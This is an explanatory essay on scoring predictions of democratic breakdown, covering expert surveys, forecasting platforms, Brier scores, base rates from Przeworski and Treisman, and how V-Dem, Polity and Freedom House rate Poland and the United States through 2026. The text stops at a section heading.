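# How Accurate Have Predictions of Democratic Breakdown Been?

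## Who makes these predictions and how they are scored

A prediction of democratic breakdown is a claim that a country's voters will lose the power to remove their rulers through reasonably free and fair elections. Since Donald Trump won the United States presidency in November 2016, historians, political scientists, journalists and professional forecasters have made many such predictions about the United States and other countries, including Hungary, Poland and Turkey. Some are warnings in words and others are probabilities, which matters a lot when checking them.

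In February 2017, three weeks into Trump's presidency, Kolb quoted the Yale historian Timothy Snyder in *The End of American Democracy*: "We have at most a year to defend the Republic, perhaps less." In May, the political scientist Michael K. Miller asked scholars of democracy to estimate the chance of a democratic breakdown in the United States within four years. Their answers averaged 11.1%, with a median of 7%, according to Protect Democracy's *May 2017 Democracy Index Survey Results* (2017).

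Snyder gave a deadline but named no event that would show a reader in February 2018 whether the Republic was lost. Snyder was urging people to defend it, so its survival would fit the warning about as well as its fall. Miller's scholars gave a number and a date, which a reader can score, but Miller let each of them define "breakdown", so two who both answered 10% may have had different events in mind.

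### The five kinds of forecaster

Many of the estimates for the United States come from surveys of political scientists. The Monkey Cage's *A new expert survey finds warning signs* (2017) reports that Miller invited 233 specialists and 68 replied. Bright Line Watch has surveyed a larger panel since 2017. Its *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) covers the 29th survey, which 568 political scientists answered in July 2026. They rate American democracy from 0 to 100 and estimate the probability of particular events, such as a losing candidate refusing to concede. They answer anonymously, so their reputations don't depend on their predictions.

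Other researchers build statistical models that use the features of countries where democracy failed or weakened in the past to compute a risk for each country today. Morgan, Beger and Glynn (2019), in *Varieties of Forecasts*, did this for 169 countries, looking two years ahead. V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research institute that rates political institutions around the world, describes their model in *V-Forecast*. The model averages the output of three machine-learning algorithms with access to more than 400 variables. The political scientist Daniel Treisman, writing in Good Authority, used far fewer variables: a country's income, its growth rate, its political history and how democratic its neighbours are.

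Forecasting platforms accept probabilities from anyone who registers. Metaculus forecasters don't bet money, and the site combines their forecasts into a median that gives recent ones more weight, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* explains. On prediction markets, people instead trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 20 cents on a one-dollar contract is treated as a 20% probability. Using money gives a market some protection against partisans who place many extreme bets, because other traders can profit by betting against them. Some Metaculus forecasters are now AI systems, and Bright Line Watch compares three of them with the human crowd.

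Public commentators reach far more people than any of these and seldom state a probability. Treisman's examples are Madeleine Albright, the former secretary of state, who considered fascism a graver threat than at any time since the Second World War, and the writer Andrew Sullivan, who saw the United States turning into an authoritarian state. Some commentators are more specific. In 2025 the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way wrote that American democracy "will likely break down" during Trump's second term. Davies (2025) read the passage on the radio in *Harvard professor offers a grim assessment of American democracy under Trump*. Levitsky and Way specified an event and a period, but "likely" could mean 55% or 90%, which would be scored very differently.

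Most recorded predictions by the general public come from polls. In July 2026, Bright Line Watch asked 2,750 Americans the same questions it asked its experts, including what the political system will look like in 2032. About 38% of the public thought the most likely outcome was free and fair elections with strong checks on power, compared with 17% of the experts. Another 14% of the public thought the most likely outcome was a system in which nobody can vote the country's leaders out.

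### Base rates and the fine print

These predictions are easier to judge against the base rate, which is how often the event has happened in a defined set of past cases, called the reference class. Morgan and colleagues put the base rate for a substantial move towards authoritarian government at roughly 4% per country over any two years. Their reference class includes dictatorships that become harsher as well as democracies that fail. Treisman considered only democracies that become dictatorships, and estimated the risk for the United States in 2016 at less than 1 in 3,000 a year.

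Treisman's estimate of 1 in 3,000 a year comes to about 0.13% over four years. The average estimate in Miller's survey was more than eighty times as high. Miller wrote for Protect Democracy that the survey average was orders of magnitude above what traditional models would predict, but argued that the risk would be worth taking seriously even if the average was ten times too high. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since Miller's respondents could count outcomes short of full dictatorship. The rest comes from disagreement about which past cases to compare the United States with. Treisman relied on the fact that no democracy as rich and as old as the United States had ever failed. People who think Trump's presidency is unlike anything in those cases will give that fact less weight, and Treisman allowed that the pattern could change.

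A forecast also needs resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether the event occurred. These rules can produce unexpected results. Metaculus forecasters gave a 7% chance that a senior American military leader would join an election campaign or take a civilian executive post in 2025–2026. Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral, had already filed to run for Congress less than six months after leaving active duty, which met the criteria. Two of the AI forecasters had noticed this, and Metaculus resolved the question as Yes. It annulled another question, on government approval of large mergers, because the criteria misstated what the two agencies involved do. A low score on questions like these may reflect careless reading of the criteria more than poor judgment about democracy.

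Whoever writes the questions also influences how many come true. Astral Codex Ten raises this concern about the Metaculus index, whose questions come from Bright Line Watch. One question counts payments into a cryptocurrency linked to the president as a possible bribe, a route the post says only Republicans have used so far. Questions written in 2025 will tend to reflect that year's concerns.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

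The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years collecting experts' predictions about politics and economics. According to Collins in *Expert Political judgment*, each expert spread ten points across three possible outcomes, and Tetlock then scored the answers separately for calibration and discrimination.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. About 30% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance should happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. A forecaster can have one without the other. If someone gave each of V-Dem's 169 countries a 4% chance of decline over the next two years, and about seven declined, the forecasts would be almost perfectly calibrated but would not help identify the seven. Decent calibration seems achievable for political questions.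 *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* covers three years of a tournament with thousands of forecasters and hundreds of events, in which confidence roughly matched accuracy.

The Brier score rolls both qualities into a single number. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to state anything other than what they believed, and Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed taking the squared difference between forecast and outcome. In the form now usual, the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and the score is the average squared difference over all the forecasts. Zero is perfect. A forecaster who is always certain and always wrong gets 1. (Brier added up the errors for rain and for no rain, so the original scale runs to 2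 and its numbers are twice the modern ones.)

Here are five invented forecasts about an imaginary country over one year.

| Event | Forecast | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court holds a minister in contempt | 80% | Happened | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| Prosecutors charge the opposition leader | 80% | Did not happen | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 |
| The government closes a television station | 40% | Did not happen | (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 |
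| Parliament postpones an election | 40% | Did not happen | (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 |
| The president dismisses a senior judge | 40% | Did not happen | (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 |

The squared differences add up to 1.16, and dividing by five gives a Brier score of 0.232. A calibration table sorts the same forecasts by the probability stated:

| Stated probability | Events | Happened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
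| 40% | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| 80% | 2 | 1 | 50% |

In both rows the events happened less often than the forecaster expected, and since all five are bad for democracy, the forecasts were too pessimistic. The forecaster did show some discrimination, because the one event that happened was among the two rated most likely. Five forecasts are far too few to prove either point. The 85 rain forecasts in Brier's own table were also too high. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained about half the time. Brier advised them to adjust their scale.

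The invented forecaster's score of 0.232 is slightly better than the common benchmark of 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time, whatever the outcomes. Little, in *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, calls someone who does this a "dart-throwing chimp", a term borrowed from Tetlock. But only one event in five happened, and answering 20% every time would have scored a much better 0.16.

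A little algebra explains why. Say the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster states q. The event happens with probability p and then adds (1 − q)² to the score; otherwise it adds q². On average the score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster controls only the last term, which disappears when q equals p, so forecasters do best by stating their honest estimates, as Brier intended. Somebody who always states the true frequency scores p(1 − p) over the long run. When half of all events happen, that is 0.25, the same as the chimp's score. When 4% happen, it is about 0.038. A forecaster who scored 0.10 on such events would have 60% less error than the chimp, but would still do much worse than a person who said "4%" every time and knew nothing else. For the Bright Line Watch events that Little scored, 22% of which happened, always saying "22%" would score about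 0.17.

Nobody knows the exact frequency in advance, but a close estimate scores almost as well. In Brier's example, it rained on three occasions out of ten, and a constant forecast of 30% scores 0.21 on the modern scale. A constant forecast of 20%, based on past weather, would have scored 0.22.

That tolerance becomes a weakness when events are rare. If the true rate is 4%, a person who always says 0% scores 0.040 and a person who always says 11% scores 0.043, even though the first dismisses the danger and the second gives nearly three times the true rate. For rare events, it is worth also comparing the average stated probability with how often the events happened.

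### How much one country can prove

Someone who gives an event a 20% chance expects it not to happen four times out of five, so a single non-occurrence does little to confirm or refute the forecast. The same goes for the 11.1% in Miller's survey. If a reader in 2017 found that figure and the 0.13% implied by Treisman's model equally believable, four years without a breakdown should move that reader only from even odds to about 53 to 47 in favour of the model. If the true risk were 11.1% every four years, it would take 26 independent four-year periods, more than a century, for the chance of an unbroken run of survival to fall below one in twenty. A breakdown would favour the survey's figure over the model's by more than eighty to one.

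Because breakdowns are rare, researchers ask about smaller events that happen more often, such as pardons or contempt rulings. Little had 69 events to score, with an average of 254 expert forecasts on each, or about 17,500 in all. But there were still only 69 outcomes, and they were not independent. Whether the Justice Department investigates a leading Democrat and whether federal regulators threaten a broadcaster's licence both depend on the same president, facing the same Congress and courts. Much of what people feared around the November 2024 election, such as a disputed count turning violent, depended on Trump losing, so those dangers receded together when he won.

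Little concedes in a footnote that the outcomes are almost certainly correlated, which makes it hard to put a margin of error on the results. By a standard formula, N outcomes with an average correlation of r between them carry about as much information as N / (1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones. If r were 0.1, a figure chosen for illustration, 69 events would carry about as much information as nine independent ones, and if r were 0.3, about as much as three.

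Adding countries and decades therefore helps more than adding questions about Washington in a single year. But countries are not fully separate tests either, because democracies tend to cluster. Treisman included neighbours' scores in the model for this reason.

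## What counts as a democratic breakdown

Political scientists define democratic breakdown differently. The simplest test is whether voters can still remove their rulers through reasonably free and fair elections, and V-Dem's definition is close to this. V-Dem's annual survey, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), uses "backsliding" for any decline that starts in a democracy, and "democratic breakdown" only if that decline ends in autocracy.

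Democratic erosion, also called backsliding, is the gradual weakening of elections, courts, the press or other checks. It can stop, reverse or continue until democracy is gone. V-Dem's researchers look for yearly falls of more than 0.01 on an electoral democracy index that runs from 0 to 1, and they record an episode of erosion if the falls add up to more than 0.1.

When a country drops into one of V-Dem's autocratic categories, V-Dem records a breakdown only if the country is still an autocracy at its next national election. Zambia dropped back into the autocratic group in 2025, but V-Dem hasn't yet recorded a new breakdown there. A country could therefore be an autocracy in V-Dem's data for several years before V-Dem records a breakdown.

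### Coups and competitive authoritarianism

In a military coup, soldiers take power by force or the threat of it, usually within days, as in Myanmar in 2021. In a self-coup, the person who seizes power already holds office, as when Tunisia's elected president, Kais Saïed, suspended parliament in 2021 and went on to rule by decree. Forecasts of both kinds of coup are fairly easy to check because coups have a date, which erosion seldom does. Rau and Stokes (2025) note in *Reply to Fiscella* that threats to democracy in earlier decades tended to be military coups, and that erosion has become distinctly more common over the past 25 years.

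Competitive authoritarianism is the hardest of these terms to classify. In *The Price of American Authoritarianism*, a Foreign Affairs essay, Levitsky, Way and Ziblatt (2026) use it for a system in which parties really compete but incumbents routinely use the state to punish critics and weaken opponents. The opposition can still win. In India, Indira Gandhi's government jailed 676 opposition politicians within a day of declaring an emergency in 1975, and it had arrested more than 110,000 critics and activists by the end of 1976. Many opposition leaders were still in prison when Gandhi called an election in January 1977, but their coalition won it.

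Under competitive authoritarianism, voters can remove their rulers, but not through a fair election. Whether that counts as a breakdown depends on how much unfairness "reasonably free and fair" allows, and there is no agreed limit. Harvard Kennedy School, summarising the essay in its account of a webinar with Levitsky, calls competitive authoritarianism neither full democracy nor full authoritarianism. That may be accurate, but a forecaster answering a yes-or-no question still has to decide whether it counts as a breakdown.

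### Where the main measures draw the line

V-Dem's Regimes of the World scale has four categories. A closed autocracy has no multiparty elections for the executive. An electoral autocracy holds such elections, but they are not free and fair enough, or people lack the freedom to speak and organise that would make them meaningful. An electoral democracy meets those standards. A liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, and it protects civil liberties and equality before the law. The dividing line between democracy and autocracy is between electoral democracy and electoral autocracy.

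Many countries are close to that line. Nord and colleagues count 87 democracies at the end of 2025, but they calculate that, given measurement error, the true number could be anywhere from 74 to 95. They add a plus or minus to the label of any country that might belong in the category above or below.

V-Dem's liberal democracy index measures much the same things on a continuous scale from 0 to 1. It shows erosion that doesn't change a country's category, but it has no cut-off for democracy, so anyone who uses it to identify a breakdown has to choose one.

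The Polity project, run by the Center for Systemic Peace, rates countries from −10 to +10 on how they choose their chief executive, what limits that executive faces and how open political competition is. Countries that score 6 or more count as democracies. Freedom House, a research and advocacy group in Washington, gives up to 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties, and sorts countries into Free, Partly Free and Not Free. Because civil liberties carry more weight, a country can lose many points while its elections stay much the same.

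Bright Line Watch's 0–100 rating has no cut-off either. For comparison, its experts gave an imaginary illiberal democracy 47 and an imaginary strong democracy 93. In July 2026 they gave the United States 60, and they had recently given Poland 63 and Mexico 60. V-Dem classes Poland as an electoral democracy and Mexico as a borderline electoral autocracy, so a country rated about 60 could be on either side of V-Dem's line between democracy and autocracy.

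### Poland, 2015 to 2023

The nationalist and conservative Law and Justice party won power in Poland in 2015. Over the next eight years it filled the Constitutional Tribunal with its own choices, gave politicians control over the council that nominates judges, and used public television to promote itself. Elections continued, and in October 2023 the party lost its majority. A broad coalition under Donald Tusk took over.

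V-Dem codes Poland's case as erosion that reversed before a breakdown. Poland's score on the liberal democracy index has risen by 0.23 since 2022 but is still below its 2015 level, and Nord and colleagues note that some of what Law and Justice did has been hard to undo. The Foreign Affairs essay is less clear. Levitsky and colleagues list Poland with Hungary, Turkey and Venezuela as authoritarian governments whose methods Trump followed, but their list of competitive authoritarian regimes a few paragraphs earlier includes Venezuela, Turkey, Hungary and India, and not Poland.

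A 2016 prediction that Polish democracy would break down was wrong by V-Dem's coding. But the best evidence that Poles could still vote their government out came only when they did so in 2023. If Law and Justice had narrowly held on, with the same courts and television coverage, some observers would probably now describe its eight years in power as a breakdown. Any definition that depends on whether voters can remove a government has this weakness, because in a close case nobody knows whether they can until the government loses.

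### The United States, 2025 to 2026

In *The Path to American Authoritarianism* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025), Levitsky and Way wrote that American democracy would probably break down, by which they meant that the country would no longer meet the usual criteria for liberal democracy. That is a much lower bar for breakdown than V-Dem's, since a country can fail to be a liberal democracy and still hold free and fair elections.

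By the end of the year, they and Daniel Ziblatt of Harvard judged that the United States had crossed into competitive authoritarianism and was no longer a full democracy like Canada or Germany. Their evidence was mostly about the conditions under which the opposition competes. The administration had replaced professional staff at the Justice Department and the FBI with loyalists and opened investigations into critics. Some large Democratic donors, including Reid Hoffman, had cut back their giving. Large, top-tier law firms had represented the plaintiffs in roughly 75% of the lawsuits against Trump's executive orders in his first term, but only 15% in 2025.

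In *Competitive Authoritarianism in America*, Levitsky and Way (2026) later scored the United States on the eleven criteria they had used for 35 regimes in earlier research. They found it comparable to Hungary under Viktor Orbán and far milder than Russia or Serbia in the 1990s.

V-Dem's researchers code Hungary in 2025 as an electoral autocracy and the United States as an electoral democracy with a plus, meaning it might still belong among the liberal democracies. But the American score on the liberal democracy index fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, and the country lost its place among the liberal democracies for the first time in more than 50 years. The legislature's ability to constrain the president fell most, from 0.86 to 0.61 in one year.

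V-Dem's experts reassess the quality of elections only in years when a country holds them. The election items in the American score for 2025 therefore describe the November 2024 vote, which Nord and colleagues consider free and fair. If the playing field tilted during 2025, as Levitsky and Way believe, those items could not reflect it. V-Dem will not publish scores covering the 2026 midterms until next year.

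Bright Line Watch asked its experts in July 2026 to pick the best of four descriptions of the current system. About 55% chose free and fair elections with moderate checks on those in power, and 41% chose unfair elections with weak checks, which is close to a definition of competitive authoritarianism. Another 3% chose free and fair elections with strong checks, and 1% thought that voters could no longer remove their leaders. The disagreement has little to do with counting votes, since 82% of the experts were confident that votes in the November congressional elections would be counted as voters intended. At least a fifth of all the experts must therefore have trusted the count and still called the elections unfair. Only 4% thought that district boundaries favoured neither party.

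CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups, made the case for calling the midterms unfair in *USA* (2026), published the day before the vote. It reported that a weakened Voting Rights Act had allowed aggressive gerrymandering, that the federal government had collected voter data, run error-prone citizenship checks and tried to restrict postal voting, and that armed agents had questioned voters.

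The president's party still lost the midterms, and the Democrats won the House, the Senate and governorships around the country. The Stanford political scientist Michael McFaul stated his conclusion in the title of *Democracy in America Bent but Did Not Break* (McFaul 2026). *What the midterm showed about American democracy* (Sides and Lee 2026) returns to Frances Lee's September prediction that the elections would follow the normal pattern for midterms, and that if they did not, Lee's optimism was wrong. Afterwards Lee thought the forecast had been too cautious. Turnout was the second-highest for a midterm in more than a century, and gerrymandering had not protected the party in power.

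Before the vote, Levitsky and Way expected the opposition to return to power through elections, but warned that this would not mean democracy had survived intact, because oppositions do win unfair elections. They are right that a defeat for the governing party doesn't prove the contest was fair. It shows only that any unfairness was too small to outweigh the swing against an unpopular president. But their position also means that who wins cannot settle whether the label fits, so testing it requires going through the eleven criteria one by one.

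Polity has given the United States the harshest rating of all. It lowered the country's score to 5, just below Polity's threshold for democracy, at the end of 2020, and raised it back to 8 for 2021. From January 2025 it scored the country at 0, after a Supreme Court ruling on presidential immunity that it treated as removing the limits on executive authority. That score is hard to reconcile with the same court's ruling against Trump's tariffs in early 2026.

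Freedom House's score for the United States fell much less, from 93 in 2005 to 81 in the 2026 edition of its annual report, and is still well within the Free category. Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026), a quarterly review, rates elections as "under pressure" and gives its most serious warning to government accountability and the media.

Take the prediction "The United States will stop being a democracy by 2026", and read "by 2026" generously, to include the November midterms:

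| Measure | The United States | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| V-Dem's four categories | Electoral democracy at the end of 2025 | False |
| The same, if "democracy" means liberal democracy | Lost that status in 2025 | True |
| V-Dem's liberal democracy index | 0.57, down from 0.79 in 2023 | No cut-off |
| Polity | 0 from January 2025, where 6 is the minimum | True |
| Freedom House | 81 out of 100, Free | False |
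| Bright Line Watch's rating | 60 out of 100 | No cut-off |
| Bright Line Watch's four descriptions | 58% of experts chose one with free and fair elections | False, by majority |
| Levitsky and Way's criteria | Competitive authoritarianism | True, if that is not democracy |
| Voters can remove those in power | Ruling party lost both houses of Congress in 2026 | False so far |

The last row needs the words "so far" because the presidency was not on the ballot. Most of the disagreement in the table comes from the measures' different thresholds.

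### Are the coders getting gloomier?

Nearly all of these measures depend on people's judgment, so scores may have fallen partly because the people giving them have become more pessimistic. Little and Meng (2024) made this argument about global scores in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*. They collected indicators that need little interpretation, such as how well incumbents do in elections and how many journalists are killed, and found little sign of global democratic decline over the previous decade. Expert-based indices showed a decline over the same period.

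Little and Meng considered two explanations for the gap. Leaders who want to weaken democracy may have learned subtler methods that leave incumbents' vote shares looking normal. Alternatively, as the media wrote more about backsliding, expert coders may have begun to mark countries down for conduct they would once have let pass. This second explanation requires coders to have grown harsher over time, because a coder who was always too harsh would give low scores but not falling ones. Little and Meng suspect that it accounts for at least part of the gap, but they do not claim to have ruled out the first.

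V-Dem researchers Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues disagreed with Little and Meng in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They argued that any measure of democracy has to trade coverage of the concept against the risk of bias, and that easily counted indicators leave out a great deal. They also objected that Little and Meng's index had missing values and gave odd results for some countries. To look for bias, they compared several editions of V-Dem's dataset to see whether experts consistently revised their scores downwards, and they were not persuaded that pessimism explained the decline.

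*Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, a 2024 study of Bright Line Watch's surveys, reports that experts who had also coded for V-Dem, or who were vocal about American democracy on Twitter, rated the United States no more pessimistically than other experts did. This suggests that activists did not skew the average, but it doesn't rule out that the whole profession became more pessimistic.

*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024) tried to find a middle way by predicting the scores of three well-known indices from observable facts alone. The predicted scores show backsliding, but it starts later and is milder than in some of the original indices, with at most a modest fall in the average level of democracy. Freedom House's scores matched the observable record particularly badly.

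Little and Meng (2024), in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, ended the exchange by listing what everyone accepted, including that backsliding and breakdown are happening in at least some countries. The dispute is mainly about the world average and bears less on any single country in a single year. For example, if coders' standards tightened enough to lower every country's score by 0.012 a year, a country that had not changed would cross V-Dem's 0.1 threshold for an episode of erosion in the ninth year. The United States fell 0.18 on the liberal democracy index in one year, which such slow drift could not produce.

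A sudden change in experts' mood in early 2025 could have made that fall look bigger than it was, though. Wike (2026), in *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy*, found that V-Dem, Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit all lowered the American score for 2025. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since all three rely on the judgment of experts who follow the same news. But much of what V-Dem's report describes is a matter of record. Trump dismissed independent inspectors general at 17 or more agencies and signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, nearly all of them minor. The experts' mood could still have influenced how many points they took off for these events.

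### Scoring forecasts against expert ratings

Forecasters and the experts who score democracy may share the same errors. Bright Line Watch asks political scientists to make predictions, and V-Dem relies heavily on political scientists for its scores. If both groups became more pessimistic at the same time, a forecast of falling scores would come true without democracy getting any worse, and the forecasters would look more accurate than they were.

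Counting events avoids this problem but can miss some forms of erosion. People loyal to Orbán came to own more than 500 Hungarian news outlets, according to Levitsky and colleagues, but a count of murdered or jailed journalists would show nothing unusual. The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (2025) notes that subjective measures are more open to bias, while objective ones can miss aspects of erosion that are hard to measure.

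The choice of measure should probably depend on the forecast. Forecasts of outright breakdown can be judged largely by observable events, because whether a governing party held a national election, lost it and left office is a public fact. Judging forecasts of erosion usually requires expert ratings, and it helps to check whether those ratings moved along with things anyone could count.

A forecasting question that relies on V-Dem should also name the edition of the dataset that will be used to resolve it. V-Dem recalculates its scores for all past years in each new edition, and its researchers sometimes identify an episode of erosion only years after it began. A forecast that is wrong according to the 2026 edition could be right according to the 2028 edition.

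## How often democracies break down

Once researchers have defined breakdown, they can calculate how often it happens. They list every democracy in every year, so a country that was a democracy from 1960 to 1979 adds 20 country-years. Dividing the number of breakdowns by the number of country-years gives the average hazard, which is the chance that a democracy fails in any one year.

Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, counted 39 breakdowns in 1,611 country-years, or 2.4% a year, across 135 countries between 1950 and 1990. Przeworski counts a country as a democracy if voters can defeat the government under the rules that brought it to power, and if the government doesn't answer to an unelected body such as the army (Przeworski 2004, *Capitalism, Development, and Democracy*). V-Dem's rate of about 4% over two years is similar, although it includes dictatorships that became harsher.

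The average hides large differences between rich and poor countries:

| Income per person (1985 dollars) | Democratic country-years | Breakdowns | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 72 | 9 | 12.5% |
| 1,001–2,000 | 245 | 14 | 5.7% |
| 2,001–3,000 | 184 | 7 | 3.8% |
| 3,001–4,000 | 150 | 5 | 3.3% |
| 4,001–5,000 | 107 | 2 | 1.9% |
| 5,001–6,000 | 113 | 1 | 0.9% |
| 6,001–7,000 | 121 | 1 | 0.8% |
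| Above 7,000 | 619 | 0 | 0% |

The only breakdown of a democracy with an income between $6,001 and $7,000 per person was in Argentina, where the army took power in 1976. Argentina's income the year before was $6,055 per person, and no richer democracy had ever failed. Thirty-two democracies had spent a combined 736 years above that income. By 1999 the total was about 1,000 years in 35 democracies, according to Przeworski. The $6,055 is in 1985 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries. Some later writers give it as 1975 dollars, probably because the Argentine figure is for 1975, and this error roughly doubles the threshold in today's money.

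Democracies also failed more often when incomes were falling, at a rate of 5.2% a year compared with 1.6% when incomes were rising. A single year of falling incomes was enough to raise the risk, regardless of growth in earlier years. Democracies with per capita incomes above $6,055 went through a combined 252 years of economic crisis without a failure.

Przeworski and Limongi suggest a reason why democracies are more likely to survive in rich countries. Political groups can accept election results and receive some share of the national income, or they can fight for a dictatorship and perhaps get all of it. Fighting is less attractive in a rich country because the extra income is worth less to people who already live well, and whatever the fight destroys takes longer to rebuild. Przeworski and Limongi call this explanation plausible but hard to prove.

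### Treisman's model

Sorting democracies by income and growth already leaves several groups with one breakdown or none. If a researcher also sorted them by age and by their neighbours' politics, most groups would be empty. Treisman instead used a survival model, a statistical model that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. It starts with a baseline risk of breakdown, which can rise or fall as a democracy ages, and multiplies it by a factor for each of the country's characteristics.

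Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, gives the details. The main version covers 3,656 country-years, going back to the 19th century, and counts a breakdown whenever a country's Polity score falls below 6. These factors made a clear difference:

| Difference between two democracies | Yearly risk of breakdown |
|---|---|
| Income per person twice as high | 35% lower |
| Economic growth one percentage point faster | 8% lower |
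| Polity score one point higher the year before | 16% lower |
| Neighbours' average Polity score one point higher | 9% lower |
| One more breakdown in the country's past | More than four times as high |

A longer history of democracy also lowered the risk. Having a president rather than a prime minister made no clear difference, and neither did the end of the Cold War. More unequal countries did not fail more often, although fewer countries had data on inequality.

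Treisman's 2018 article for Good Authority applied an earlier version of the method to the United States. The estimated risk reached almost 1 in 25 a year in the 19th century, rose a little during the Great Depression and then fell steadily, to less than 1 in 3,000 by 2016. Commentators at the time were comparing the country with Germany before Hitler and Chile before Pinochet. Treisman estimated that the risk was 78 times higher in Germany in 1932, and 203 times higher in Chile in 1972, than in the United States.

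Those figures multiply out to at most about 2.6% for Germany and 6.8% for Chile. A forecaster using this model would have expected both democracies to survive another year, even in the last year before they collapsed. That isn't necessarily a fault in the model, because a low yearly probability doesn't rule out a breakdown.

The estimates also vary with the factors included and the measure of democracy used. In the 2021 version, Germany's risk was 115 times the American one and Chile's was 234 times, but leaving out three factors that made no clear difference changed these to 62 and 154 times. The choice of measure matters much more. Treisman put the yearly risk that the United States would stop being a democracy at 0.04% on Polity's scale and 0.07% on V-Dem's, and the risk that it would lose Freedom House's "Free" status at 0.6%. On a fourth measure, which records whether a country holds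 competitive elections with nearly universal suffrage, the risk was one in five million. The highest of these estimates is 30,000 times the lowest, and Treisman advises readers not to take the exact figures too seriously.

The American risk is very small in every version. For it to reach Chile's level, the American economy would have to shrink by about 62% in a year on the Polity version, or 42% on V-Dem's. The published article, *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (Treisman 2023), again concludes that the probability of an American breakdown is extremely low.

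### From one year to ten

Most predictions cover more than a year. If the hazard is h, a democracy survives one year with probability 1 − h, and it survives T years with probability (1 − h)^T. The chance that it breaks down at some point in those T years is therefore

1 − (1 − h)^T

At an annual hazard of 1 in 3,000, the chance that a democracy breaks down within ten years is 1 − (2,999/3,000)^10, or about 0.3%. At 1 in 25, it is 1 − 0.96^10, or about 34%. Adding up ten years at 4% would give 40%, which is too high because a democracy that has already failed cannot fail again. The formula requires a constant hazard, so 34% is the risk over a decade spent entirely at the 19th-century peak.

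*Why Democracies Survive* (Brownlee and Miao, 2022) estimated the chance that a democracy would last 20 years, based on 235 spells of democracy between 1920 and 2019, or 5,563 country-years. The chance was slightly better than one in three at a non-oil income of $1,000 per person, 60% at $5,000, 75% at $10,000 and 97% at $20,000. A 97% chance of lasting 20 years is equivalent to about a 0.15% chance of breaking down each year.

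*Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* (Klimm, 2022) ignored income and used only year-to-year changes in Polity scores between 1800 and 2018. In its simulations, half of the countries that started with the top score had become autocracies after 244 years, which is equivalent to a constant rate of 0.28% a year. The paper counted only falls below zero, and counting falls below 6, as Treisman did, would give a higher rate.

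| Estimate | Over one year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Good Authority: United States in 2016 | Below 0.033% | Below 0.33% |
| Brownlee and Miao: a democracy with $20,000 per person | 0.15% | 1.5% |
| Klimm: a country with the top Polity score | 0.28% | 2.8% |
| Treisman: United States losing "Free" status | 0.6% | 5.8% |
| Przeworski and Limongi: all democracies, 1950–1990 | 2.4% | 22% |
| Good Authority: United States at its 19th-century peak | 4% | 34% |

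### The argument that rich, old democracies are safe

Many people conclude from figures like these that the baseline expectation should be that the United States will almost certainly not become a dictatorship. Little made this argument on Twitter in August 2020, on the grounds that the countries that had become dictatorships were far poorer than the United States and had not been consolidated democracies for nearly as long. Skeptonomics' *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US* quotes his post and disputes it.

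According to this argument, hardly any democracy as rich or as old as the United States has ever failed, so the yearly risk for such countries must be close to zero. For the argument to hold, the United States must belong in this group, the danger it faces now must be of a kind that the others have withstood, and whatever protected them must still work. Critics have objected to every step.

### Has no rich democracy failed?

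The pattern that rich democracies survive has become less consistent since 1997. Brownlee and Miao accept that Turkey stopped being an electoral democracy sometime between 2016 and 2018, when it was about 70% richer than Argentina had been in 1975, but they treat it as an outlier. Treisman wrote in 2018 that no democracy had failed with an income above $22,000 per person. By 2021 the highest income at which one had failed was $26,000, because V-Dem and Freedom House had both downgraded Hungary.

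Hungary's income per person, $25,703, is above Przeworski's threshold. The threshold is $6,055 in 1985 dollars, and American prices have roughly tripled since then, so it is about $18,000 in today's money. Kaufman (2025), in *Democratic Resilience in the United States*, uses the same income figure but puts Hungary below the threshold, because Kaufman treats the $6,055 as 1975 dollars and converts it to $35,966.

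A rule with an income threshold in fixed dollars will probably have more exceptions as middle-income countries grow past it. A breakdown in the United States would be a very large exception, though. US income per person was $55,000 in 2018, compared with $26,000 for Hungary on the same scale, and the oldest democracy in Treisman's data to fail without a foreign invasion had lasted 52 years.

In 2025 the United States dropped out of V-Dem's top category, liberal democracy, despite being richer and longer-standing than any country that had previously done so in Treisman's data. The richest had been Poland in 2016, with an income of $25,000 per person, and the longest-standing had been Portugal in 2020, after 44 years. The United States had more than twice Poland's income and had been a liberal democracy for more than 50 years.

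Polity put the United States below its own threshold for democracy at the end of 2020 and again from January 2025. Taken at face value, these scores mean that an event with a yearly risk of about 1 in 2,500 in Treisman's model happened twice in just over four years. Treisman left out the 2020 downgrade, arguing that Polity's reasons contradicted its own earlier practice. He was probably right, since American voters had just removed a president. But if coders make a mistake of that size even once in a thousand country-years, their data cannot measure a risk as low as 1 in 2,500.

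### No failures, but how much risk?

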